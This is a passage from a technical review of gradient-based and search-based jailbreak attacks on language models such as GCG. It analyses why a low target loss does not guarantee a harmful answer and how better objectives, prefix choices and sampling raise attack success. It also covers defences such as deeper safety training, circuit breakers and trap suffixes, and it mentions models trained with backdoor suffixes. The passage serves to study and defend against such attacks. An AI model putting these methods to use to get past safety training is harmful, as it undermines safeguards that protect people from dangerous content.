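They conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than random choice. However, the score may be a poor measure of the gradient's usefulness to GCG, which uses only the top 256 tokens. The first $d$ entries of two random rankings of $n$ tokens share a fraction $d/n$ on average, so the score of 0.50 for random rankings suggests that the average gives nearly equal weight to every depth, down to the bottom of the list. If the gradient put the best 256 of 32,000 tokens in perfect order and the rest in random order, an evenly weighted score would be only about 0.535. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it would be about 0.511, and the gradient's actual score on Llama 3 was 0.517. The gradient could therefore score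 only slightly above 0.50 and still produce a useful shortlist.

Wang and colleagues compared GCG with a search that picks replacement tokens at random, testing both on 200 requests. Nearly every attack on Vicuna and Mistral succeeded with either method. The table shows success rates in percent for the two models that resisted more, and also covers their own method, functional homotopy.

| Search | Llama 3, 500 steps | Llama 3, 1,000 steps | Llama 2, 500 steps | Llama 2, 1,000 steps |
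|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 33.5 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Functional homotopy | 46.0 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 99.5 |

For the same number of steps, GCG did clearly better than random swaps on both models. But computing the gradient makes each step take 85% longer, so 500 steps of GCG take about as long as 925 random steps. On Llama 3, 1,000 random steps did slightly better than 500 steps of GCG, at 47.0% against 44.5%. On Llama 2, the random steps did much worse, at 37.5% against 53.5%, which is not a "marginal" difference. Whether the gradient was worth the extra time depended on the model.

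If the gradient were accurate, sampling would be unnecessary, because the top-ranked swap would also be the best one. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo et al., 2024) makes this point and measures how much GCG relies on its extra evaluations. With 20 candidates per step instead of 512, drawn from much shorter shortlists, the share of runs in which the model produced the exact target string fell from 60% to 54% on Llama 2 and from 95% to 73% on Mistral.

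Li, Guo and colleagues also looked for the source of the error. Each layer of these models adds the output of a module to the module's input, so the gradient is a sum of two parts, one that passes through the module and one that bypasses it. On Llama 2, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions in most layers. Reducing the first part raised the share of exact matches from 54% to 72%, while reducing the second lowered it to zero. So the gradient contains information about which swaps will help, and a distorted gradient can ruin the search.

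In another test, they changed suffix tokens at random and compared the resulting loss with a linear estimate based on the model's internal state. The correlation was above 0.8 after the 14th layer. The linear estimate therefore seems fairly accurate in the later layers, and much of the error probably arises between the swapped token and the middle of the model.

The gradient may also help to choose the position. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, Li, Hao and colleagues found that the best swaps usually replaced tokens whose partial derivative was positive. This fits the formula $g_b - g_a$, which predicts a larger drop when $g_a$ is high. GCG ignores $g_a$ because it picks positions at random. Their method replaces only tokens with a positive derivative, and it raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 54% to 74%. It also changes several tokens at once, which in principle allows a jump like the one from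 aa to bb, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of using the gradient to choose positions.

Chance strongly affects the results of these searches. Li, Guo and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama 2, each time optimising one suffix on ten requests and testing it on 510 others. The success rate ranged from 0.4% to 55.8% across the runs.

All these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *An Open Framework for Unifying and Advancing Discrete Text Optimization*, compared 14 search methods on four open models, the newest of which, Gemma 4, came out in 2026. They used 15 requests with three random seeds each, gave every run about as much computation as one original GCG run, and ranked the methods by final target loss. GCG's average rank was about 5, while that of PAL, a GCG variant with slightly different candidate sampling, was about 3. When they replaced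 PAL's gradient with random numbers, its average rank worsened to about 5, similar to GCG's.

In this comparison, a difference of more than 1.48 in average rank is statistically significant. The gradient therefore improved PAL, but the changes in sampling made about as much difference. Ranks don't show how far apart the losses were, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not check for harmful answers in this experiment. The relaxed methods they tested, including GBDA, did worse than most of the token searches.

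### Starting from an easier problem

Functional homotopy, the method in the last row of the table, had the highest success rates on Llama 2 and Llama 3 without using token gradients in its search. A homotopy is a gradual change from one function into another. Homotopy methods solve an easy problem first, then repeatedly change it slightly and solve the new version starting from the previous solution, until they reach the hard problem.

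Wang and colleagues apply this idea to the model's weights, which, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. They fine-tune a copy of the safety-tuned model to refuse less, saving intermediate versions. They start the search on a weakened version, where a successful suffix is easy to find, then carry the suffix back through stronger versions to the original model. At each stage, they make random token swaps to restore any effectiveness the suffix has lost. The table counts only search steps, not fine-tuning.

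A small guarantee holds if moving from one version to the next changes the loss of every suffix by at most $\delta$. A suffix with loss $c$ on one version then has a loss of at most $c + \delta$ on the next. After 50 versions, the bound is $c + 50\delta$ unless the search lowers the loss along the way, which is not guaranteed. The pseudocode specifies only that each stage "ideally" ends below the chosen threshold.

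The two-token losses show why. Suppose the weakened model has a loss of 0 on aa and 1 on bb, while ab and ba have a loss of 2 throughout. As the model returns to its original weights, the loss rises steadily to 1 on aa and falls steadily to 0 on bb. Halfway through, the best suffix changes from aa to bb, even though every loss has changed smoothly. A search that starts at aa, makes only single swaps and accepts only improvements stays at aa, because either swap would raise the loss to 2.

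Now suppose that the weakened model's loss on aa is 3 instead, and that bb has a loss of 0 throughout. An exhaustive search starting from aa would now move to ab or ba and then to bb, which is still the best suffix once the original weights are restored. The final problem is the same in both cases, so whether the method works depends on the path from the weakened model to the original.

Homotopy methods have convergence proofs for some continuous problems. Wang and colleagues mention the interior-point method, whose analysis follows the solution along a continuous path as the problem changes. A search over tokens has no such path, because the solution can change only by jumping from one suffix to another.

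### A convergence rate that assumes smoothness

Another way to get a theorem about text is to assume that the loss varies smoothly with the meaning of the prompt. *MAPGD* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for ordinary prompt optimisation, such as improving the instructions for classifying statements as true or false. Several instances of a language model, each with its own role, criticise the current prompt's mistakes, and these criticisms take the place of gradients. The program groups the criticisms by meaning, a language model merges each group and uses the result to rewrite the prompt, and the program keeps the versions that do best on test examples.

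Han and colleagues state a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. If the loss is convex and changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, and the allowed region has diameter $D$, they prove that the expected excess loss of the average prompt is at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$. For a non-convex loss, they prove only that the average squared gradient shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. In their introduction, they claim "almost sure convergence to a local optimum", which neither result establishes.

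Distance here means distance in a semantic space, where an encoder maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. Han and colleagues acknowledge that prompts are discrete and that they assume smoothness in this space. The assumption is harmless in one sense, because a smooth function can pass through any finite set of losses if the prompts have different vectors, but it matters how steep that function has to be.

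The prompts "Answer Yes if the statement is true" and "Answer Yes if the statement is false" differ in one word, so an encoder may place them close together, say 0.2 apart. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly with the first prompt, about 90% of its answers with the second would be wrong. The error rate then changes by 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, so $G$ is at least 4. If all the vectors have length 1, $D$ can be as large as 2, and the bound becomes $8/\sqrt{T}$. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information until after round 64. The experiments ran for at most 10 rounds, where the bound is about 2.5.

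The proof also describes a different procedure from the one in the experiments. The procedure in the proof subtracts a multiple of a gradient from the prompt's vector, while the experiments use a language model to generate a new text. The bound for a convex loss applies to the average of all the vectors, which may not correspond to any text.

The proof's remaining assumption is that the merged criticisms, on average, point in a direction that lowers the loss. The encoder gives a criticism such as "the labels are ambiguous" a position in the semantic space, but that position isn't the direction in which the prompt should move. Even if criticisms could be turned into directions, someone would have to measure whether those directions lower the loss.

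## Why a low loss need not produce a harmful answer

Suppose a search ends with a suffix of actual tokens and a low discrete loss. If the loss is low enough, it determines how the answer begins, at least under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable next token. It does not determine what the model writes after that.

### What a low loss guarantees

If the target loss is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, the whole target prefix has a probability above one half. That probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of the prefix's tokens. None of them can exceed 1, so each must also be above one half. Each target token is therefore the most likely one given the target tokens before it, so greedy decoding produces the whole prefix.

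This holds for any model and any prefix, provided that the model receives the same tokens that the search used to compute the loss. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each of ten target tokens has a probability of 0.4 and no other token has more than 0.3, greedy decoding still reproduces the prefix, although the loss is about 9.2. But no higher threshold would work in every case. If the first target token has a probability of 0.49 and a refusal word has 0.51, greedy decoding chooses the refusal word, although the loss may be as low as 0.713.

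The guarantee is weaker if the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A loss of 0.693 then means that half the answers begin with the prefix. The loss has to be about 0.01 for 99% of them to begin with it.

Geisler and colleagues describe a Gemma 1.1 suffix whose loss was below about 0.51, low enough that greedy decoding had to reproduce the prefix, but the model then continued harmlessly.

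### Averages that hide a refusal

Attack programs often average the loss over the tokens of the prefix, and this average can be small even when the whole prefix is unlikely. With 20 tokens, the guarantee applies only if the mean is below about 0.035. A mean of 0.1 corresponds to a total loss of 2.0, which gives the prefix a probability of 0.135.

The outcome then depends on how the loss is distributed across the tokens. If it is spread evenly, every token has a probability of about 0.905 and greedy decoding reproduces the prefix. If all of it falls on the first token, that token has a probability of 0.135 and the others have a probability of 1. Greedy decoding would then miss the prefix if a refusal word had a probability of 0.8 in the first position, because it would choose that word instead. Random sampling would produce the full prefix 13.5% of the time in both cases.

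The loss uses each target token's probability given all the earlier target tokens, so later tokens can have a probability near 1 even if the model never generates them. Much of the prefix restates the request, and that text is easy to predict after a compliant first word.

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) examined a GCG run on Llama 2 for one randomly chosen request and found that some suffixes with a low loss failed. These suffixes had a much higher loss on the first token than on later ones, and the model tended to open with a refusal and keep refusing. Liao and Sun relate this to exposure bias, a known problem with models that learn to predict each token from correct earlier tokens but must generate text from their own earlier tokens.

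One remedy is to give the early tokens more weight. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues use weights that fall from almost 1 for the first token to 0.5 for the last. If these weights multiply the token losses, the example with all its loss on the first token scores 2.00 and the evenly spread one scores 1.61, so the search selects the evenly spread one, which works. As printed, however, their formula multiplies the probabilities by the weights before taking the logarithm. This only adds a constant to the loss, so it can't change how suffixes rank. They report that the suffix with the lowest weighted loss also had the highest success rate, so their program presumably weights the token losses.

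Zhou and colleagues observed that even when the new weights produced the right first token, models often began with a compliant sentence and then refused.

### Splitting the probability of harm

The decomposition from the start separates these failures:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{prefix})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix}) + P(\text{no prefix})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no prefix}).$$

The model produces the target prefix with probability $P(\text{prefix}) = e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the target loss. This probability is small if the model is unlikely to produce the prefix's first token. If the model tends to refuse, joke or stop after producing the prefix, $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$ is low.

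As the loss approaches zero, the probability of harm approaches $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the loss is 0.05 and one in ten answers that begin with the prefix is harmful. The prefix has a probability of about 0.951, so the probability of harm is between 0.095 and 0.144, however the model behaves when its answer doesn't begin with the prefix.

Lowering the loss can even make a harmful answer less likely. Suppose 10% of answers with the prefix are harmful and 30% of answers without it are. Raising the prefix's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 then reduces the probability of a harmful answer from 0.26 to 0.12. This could happen with a model that has learned to correct itself after a familiar compliant opening.

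Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled answers from 800 GCG attacks on four models and sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers, such as sarcastic or off-topic text. Direct refusals became rarer as the final loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

A follow-up experiment replaced the search with prefilling, which means writing the target prefix into the model's answer and letting the model continue. Prefilling sets $P(\text{prefix})$ to 1, so the success rate directly measures $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, which means the prefix itself was a poor target for those requests.

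The value of $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$ also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tests 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request, on a small Gemma 2 model, combining them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Some suffixes worked on far more instructions than others, although the search had used the same kind of objective for all of them. Prefilling was also more successful with most of these suffixes than with random ones. Because prefilling already supplies the prefix, that improvement must come from a higher $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$, which GCG's objective didn't measure.

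An attack can also succeed without the target prefix. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to write and revise whole prompts, which they scored by target loss without using gradients. For one model, a version of Llama 3 with additional training against attacks, the target loss stayed high throughout, but the attack succeeded on 44% of the 50 requests. The harmful answers didn't begin with the target prefix, and some began with a refusal and then complied.

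Geisler and colleagues plot a similar result for a single attack on Llama 3 that optimised a judge's score. The target loss fell at first, and the model's greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The target loss then rose again, while randomly sampled answers became more harmful.

### Calibrated surrogate losses

Machine learning often minimises a surrogate loss, and in classification there are theorems that justify this. For example, a spam filter might give each email a score $f$ and label it spam if $f$ is positive. The goal is to make few errors, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so its gradient is useless. Developers can instead minimise the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, where $y$ is 1 for spam and −1 for other email.

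Suppose that 70% of the emails with a certain set of features are spam. Their expected logistic loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-f}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{f}),$$

which is lowest at $f = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This score is positive, so the filter labels these emails as spam, which is also the choice that makes the fewest errors. The two agree for every other percentage as well. A surrogate with this property is called calibrated, because whatever minimises it also minimises the number of errors.

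Calibration also bounds the error rate of a filter whose loss is only close to the minimum. If its average logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $E$, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most $\sqrt{2E}$. For example, a filter with an excess loss of 0.005 has an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the lowest possible rate.

This works because the logistic loss and the error both depend on the score and the label. The target loss, however, depends on the probabilities of the prefix's tokens, while harm depends mostly on the text that follows them. Two models could give the prefix the same probability after every possible prompt, even if one always complies after writing it and the other always explains why it won't help. Their target losses would be identical for every prompt, but $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$ would be 1 for the first model and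 0 for the second. So no theorem can derive a positive probability of harm from the target loss alone.

A theorem would need an assumption about the continuation. If $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$ is at least $c$ for every prompt, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \ge c\,e^{-\ell}.$$

This is correct, but it requires establishing $c$ for prompts that the search has not yet found. Without a common $c$, the prompt with the lowest loss may not be the best attack. Suppose one prompt has a loss of 0.05 and a 10% chance of harm after the prefix, and another has a loss of 1.0 and an 80% chance. If we count only answers that begin with the prefix, the probability of harm is 0.095 for the first prompt and 0.294 for the second.

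If the target were a complete harmful answer, $c$ would equal 1. But a 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The bound would be valid but nearly useless, even if the model almost always gave some other harmful answer.

No published theorem seems to connect the loss on a fixed prefix to judged harm. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that, under assumptions about the model and how far the attacker can alter a request, an attacker can find a successful prompt with at least a stated probability, but the theorem doesn't involve the target loss.

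A result from October 2026 comes closer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, give each answer $y$ a harmfulness score $\psi(y) \ge 0$. Let $p(y \mid s)$ be the probability of that answer with suffix $s$, and let $H(s)$ be the average harmfulness of the model's answers. They define a new distribution over answers,

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{p(y \mid s)\,\psi(y)}{H(s)},$$

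which favours answers that are both likely and harmful. They then prove that

$$\nabla_s \log H(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\big[\nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)\big].$$

The gradient of $H$ is the sum of $\psi(y)\,p(y \mid s)\,\nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$ over all answers $y$. Dividing by $H$ gives the gradient of $\log H$ and turns the weights into $\pi_s$. To first order, therefore, making answers drawn from $\pi_s$ more likely has the same effect as raising the logarithm of the expected harm.

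Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages and logarithms, extends this to changes of any size, including token swaps. If every answer remains possible, then for any new suffix $s'$,

$$\log\frac{H(s')}{H(s)} \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid s')}{p(y \mid s)}\right].$$

If the average log-probability of these answers rises by 0.5, the expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.65. This links likelihood to harm, but the average is over complete answers, weighted by how likely they already are and how harmful they are. A prefix chosen in advance usually doesn't represent these answers. Sampling from $\pi_s$ is also difficult when harmful answers are rare. Xu and colleagues instead use texts built from the model's own output, but they don't prove that the identity holds for those texts.

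### How well the loss predicts success

Even without a theorem, the loss could be a useful predictor of attack success. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) plotted the target losses of successful and failed suffixes on Vicuna. Suffixes with a high loss generally failed, but at low losses the two groups overlapped considerably. The judge used for this plot only searched answers for refusal phrases. The target loss should predict that judge's verdicts relatively well, because a model that begins with the target prefix has at least not refused immediately. The relationship would probably have been weaker if the judge had also required useful content.

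The loss can keep falling without any attack succeeding. *Snare* (2026) reports that extending a search from 1,000 to 4,000 steps on a defended model kept lowering the average loss, while the success rate stayed at 0%.

Some evidence does support using the loss to rank prompts. In the attacks that Sabbaghi and colleagues ran on the specially trained version of Llama 3, successful attempts had a lower average loss than failed ones, both at the start and at the end. But part of this difference may come from the requests. A request that the model has little tendency to refuse is likely to have a low loss from the start and to succeed quickly. The averages would then differ even if lowering the loss had little effect on whether any particular request succeeded.

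The plot from Liao and Sun avoids this problem because it covers a single request. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to succeed, although many with a higher loss also worked. But one request to one model can't show how strong the relationship usually is.

Averaging the loss over requests can also hide differences between them. Suppose one shared suffix has a loss of 0.1 on nine requests and 9.1 on a tenth, while a second has a loss of 0.95 on all ten. The mean is 1.0 for the first suffix and 0.95 for the second, so a search that minimises the mean selects the second. That suffix gives the prefix a probability of only 0.39 on each request, while the first gives it a probability of 0.90 on nine of the ten.

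In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the individual losses hold more information than their mean. They optimised shared suffixes on 20 requests to Llama 2 and compared two rules for choosing the final one. The first picked the suffix with the lowest mean loss, while the second also considered how many requests had a loss below a threshold and how high the worst losses were. With GCG as the underlying search, the success rate on Llama 2 was 55.0% under the first rule and 78.7% under the second. Both rules used only target losses, so these losses do help to predict success, but averaging them discards some of the useful information.

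The target loss predicts immediate refusal better than it predicts harm. It should be most useful for comparing suffixes on the same request and model while the losses are still fairly high. Once the loss is below 0.1, the prefix has a probability above 0.90. Lowering the loss further can raise that probability by less than 10 percentage points, so any larger difference in success must come from how the model continues. Even the 2026 experiments by Xiao and colleagues computed losses on models from 2023 and 2024, and the relationship may differ on current ones.

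### Changing the objective

Zhu and colleagues keep the target loss but choose the prefix for each request and model. Models without safety training propose candidates, and their method keeps those that often lead to a harmful answer under prefilling and that the target model is already fairly likely to write. This raises $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$ and makes a low loss easier to reach. With the new prefixes, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 (2024) rose from 16% to 70%.

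The program uses a judge to choose the prefix, so the judge's mistakes can affect the choice. It also chooses the prefix before the search has found a suffix, and the suffix may change how the model continues.

Zhu and colleagues also allow several prefixes and minimise the negative logarithm of their total probability. This gives the search more ways to succeed, but the greedy-decoding guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two prefixes with different first words each have a probability of 0.3, and a refusal word has 0.4. The prefixes' combined probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51, which is below 0.693, but greedy decoding picks the refusal word.

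**Reward gaps.** Xie and colleagues compare a harmful answer with a harmless one, and the safety-tuned model with a reference model, such as the model before safety training. If $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the two models, $y^-$ is the harmful answer and $y^+$ the harmless one, the reward gap is

$$\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

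Each logarithm measures how much safety training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. A negative gap means that, for this prompt, the harmful answer is more probable relative to the harmless one under the safety-tuned model than under the reference model. Unlike the target loss, the gap includes the probability of a refusal that competes with the target.

They tested the measure on five models, each with a backdoor, a secret suffix that its makers had trained it to obey. With the correct backdoor, the gap was negative for nearly 99% of prompts. It was also negative for about 20% of prompts with no suffix and about 40% with another model's backdoor. A negative gap therefore suggests that an attack has succeeded but doesn't prove it.

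One reason is that the gap compares only two answers. Suppose the reference model gives each of them a probability of $10^{-3}$, while the safety-tuned model gives the harmful one $10^{-4}$ and the harmless one $10^{-6}$. The gap is about −4.6, but the model will almost certainly write something else, perhaps a refusal in different words. The gap also depends on which reference model the attacker uses and which harmless answer they happen to sample.

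**Refusal suppression.** Zhou and colleagues penalize refusal phrases anywhere in the answer, because some models comply for a sentence and then refuse. The penalty is $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of an unwanted token. It is about 2.3 at $q = 0.9$ and falls to zero as $q$ does. Simply rewarding a low probability for these phrases would be unstable, because the search could lower its total loss without limit by making one phrase ever less likely.

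The list of phrases is another surrogate, in this case for refusal. It misses refusals worded differently, as well as jokes and incomplete answers, so these are counted as successes. When Zhou and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1, a judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 80% of attacks on one set of requests as successful, while a trained classifier counted 66%. A phrase list can also classify a full, harmful answer as a refusal if the model adds a disclaimer.

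Geisler and colleagues have the model write answers and search for prompts that maximise the average score a judge gives them. If the judge is calibrated, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are harmful, for example, this average equals the probability of a harmful answer. It counts harmful answers with or without the prefix, so it addresses every failure in the decomposition. With this objective, GCG's success rate on 200 requests rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2. With projected gradient descent, the success rate on Llama 2 rose only from 17% to 22%.

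The attack's success depends on the judge's accuracy, because the search may find answers that the judge wrongly classifies as harmful. The GCG experiments used the same judge for the search and the final evaluation, so the success rate alone can't reveal this problem. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and saw no systematic errors. The search also scored at most the first 128 tokens of each answer, while the evaluation covered up to 512, so an answer could become more or less harmful after the part the search scored.

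### Convergence when sampling estimates the objective

We can still compute exact gradients for the first three objectives once the answers, prefixes and phrases are fixed, so a convergence theorem for relaxed prompts can cover them if the model is smooth. The constants change, however. For instance, the reward gap can fall far below zero, so $F_0 - F^*$ in the standard rate may be much larger than for the target loss.

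Nobody can compute an expected judge score exactly, so the search has to estimate its gradient from sampled answers. If these estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance, the usual bound on the squared gradient length after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/T$ for exact gradients. Ignoring constants, reaching a gradient of length 0.01 then takes about 100 million steps instead of 10,000. Averaging over more answers at each step reduces the noise, but the search must then generate and score more answers per step.

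Early in an attack, nearly all the answers are harmless. *Mission Impossible* notes that if an answer is harmful with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ answers on average to get a harmful one. At a probability of 0.1%, four random answers are all harmless 99.6% of the time. To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each answer's score the average score of the others. If every answer scores zero, the differences are all zero, and so is the estimated gradient. The search then appears to have reached a stationary point, when in fact none of the sampled answers was harmful. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues add a small constant, which pushes the search away from its current answers.

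The true gradient can also be close to zero for the same reason. Suppose the probability of harm along one direction is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = -14$, both this probability and its slope are about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. A search that starts there and stops when the slope is below 0.01 would stop immediately, at a prompt that almost never works. That prompt would still count as an approximate stationary point under a convergence theorem for the expected score.

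Xu and colleagues take the logarithm, which gives a slope close to 1 at the same point. But the gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the expected score divided by the expected score, and the search has to estimate both. The ratio of two estimates is generally biased even if each estimate is correct on average. If none of the sampled answers is harmful, the estimate is zero divided by zero.

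Bias in the gradient estimate is a more serious problem for a convergence proof than random noise, because more steps don't remove it. If the estimated gradient is always wrong by a vector of length $b$, the search can settle where the true gradient still has length $b$. Geisler and colleagues deliberately use a biased set of answers, which always includes a fixed compliant text, even when the model is very unlikely to write it. The set also includes the greedy answer, one random answer and, once the search has found one, the most likely harmful answer. Their version of projected gradient descent also generates answers from the rounded prompt but computes the gradient at the relaxed prompt, so the answers don't come from the distribution being differentiated.

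These choices would complicate a proof, but they helped the attack. On Llama 3, adding a random answer to the fixed compliant text left GCG's success rate at about 35%. Adding the most likely harmful answer found so far raised it to 56%, and including the greedy answer as well raised it to 73%.

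## How safety training changes what a low loss is worth

At a target loss of 0.1, any model assigns the target prefix a probability of about 0.90, but what it writes next depends on how it was trained. Safety training can weaken an attack by making the prefix so unlikely that few suffixes reach a low loss, by teaching the model to go back to refusing after it writes the prefix, or by reshaping the loss so that minimizing it leads to suffixes that produce harmless text.

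A convergence theorem can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it assumes the loss is a fixed smooth function. If safety training changes only what the model writes after the prefix, gradient descent on the relaxed problem, started from the same point, produces exactly the same prompts as it did before training.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, which it calls shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to almost zero and leaves all the later probabilities as they were. The whole answer is then very unlikely, but a suffix that restores the first token's probability also restores the whole answer's probability.

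Qi and colleagues studied Llama 2 and an early Gemma model. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-tuned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made the base model's answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

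They also compared the safety-tuned and base models' predictions token by token on the same harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When they prefilled the safety-tuned Llama 2's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

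Fine-tuning experiments also support this. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer. In a related test, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate to 88.9%, while a version that strongly penalised changes to the predictions for the first five tokens kept it at 4.6%.

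Qi and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people who write training examples rarely write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer, and because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

On a shallowly aligned model, a low loss makes a harmful answer far more likely, because the model continues from the prefix much as the base model would. It doesn't guarantee one, though, since even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the continuations were not harmful.

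A model with shallow alignment can still have information about harm later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens separates harmful from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer as the answer gets longer.

### Training a model to recover

To make the alignment deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request. The refusal came immediately in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the rest. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful, and its win rate on a general benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

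| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

If we take the five-token rates as rough estimates of $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix})$, a loss of 0.05 implied at least a 40% chance of harm before the safety training and only 2.7% after it.

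GCG lost much less of its success than prefilling did. If a suffix only made the opening likely, both success rates should have fallen by similar proportions. But the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so it may also interfere with the model's recovery. The comparison is rough because the prefilled text came from full harmful answers, while GCG aims for a short compliant opening.

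The size of the effect on GCG is uncertain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also tests recovery training on Llama 2 and reports that GCG's success rate fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. The 51.0% figure has a spread of 42.9 percentage points, so GCG seems to have succeeded on nearly everything in some runs and almost nothing in others.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the decision early in the output. Its model first writes an assessment, then a decision that determines the rest of the response. The changes from training are spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and fade after it. An attacker would have to target the decision, because a target prefix that ignores this structure would miss it.

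### R2D2 and circuit breakers

Some models have had extra training to resist attacks. R2D2's developers trained it against searches over tokens. Circuit breakers, another defence, train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when an answer turns harmful.

Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked such models with GCG, with their own search over readable prompts, and with PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model revises its prompt after each reply. The table shows success rates in percent on 50 requests.

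| Model | GCG | PAIR | Readable-prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 2 | 22 | 44 |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 6 | 32 | 70 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 98 | 100 |

The readable-prompt search, which, like GCG, minimises the target loss, brought that loss to about zero on R2D2 and got a harmful answer to every request, although GCG alone would suggest that the model is completely robust. Low-loss prompts therefore exist for R2D2 and can produce harmful answers.

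Sabbaghi and colleagues say token searches fail because they rely on eliciting only a handful of tokens. That can't be the full explanation, since their own search aimed for the same kind of opening. The searches also covered different prompts, because GCG could change only a suffix while theirs could rewrite the whole request, and there may be no short suffix that works. The table doesn't include GCG's final loss on R2D2, so it doesn't show whether GCG stalled at a high loss or found a low one that led to harmless text.

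Geisler and colleagues kept GCG as the search method but replaced its target loss with a judge's score. This raised the success rate from 2% to 23% on Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and from 35% to 73% on the undefended model. Circuit breakers therefore cut the success rate by a factor of about 17 when the attack used the target loss, but by a factor of only about three when it used the judge's score. Testing with the standard attack alone would greatly overstate how much the defence helps.

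The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 50%, but it covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. For those requests, the search started from the undefended model's harmful answers. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the text the judge counted as harmful may have been of limited use.

Geisler and colleagues expect developers to focus safety training on the compliant openings that most attacks target. As developers do this, the target loss will become a worse measure of how easily an attacker can get harmful answers.

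### A defence aimed at the search itself

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, a paper since retitled *Snare*, fine-tune a model to mislead the search. They choose 100 "trap" suffixes that are rare in ordinary text and add four terms to the training loss:

- The first gives suffixes that contain a trap a lower target loss than random suffixes.
- The second raises the target loss on the trap suffixes, so that they remain poor attacks.
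- The third makes the gradient favour trap tokens when the attacker ranks possible swaps.
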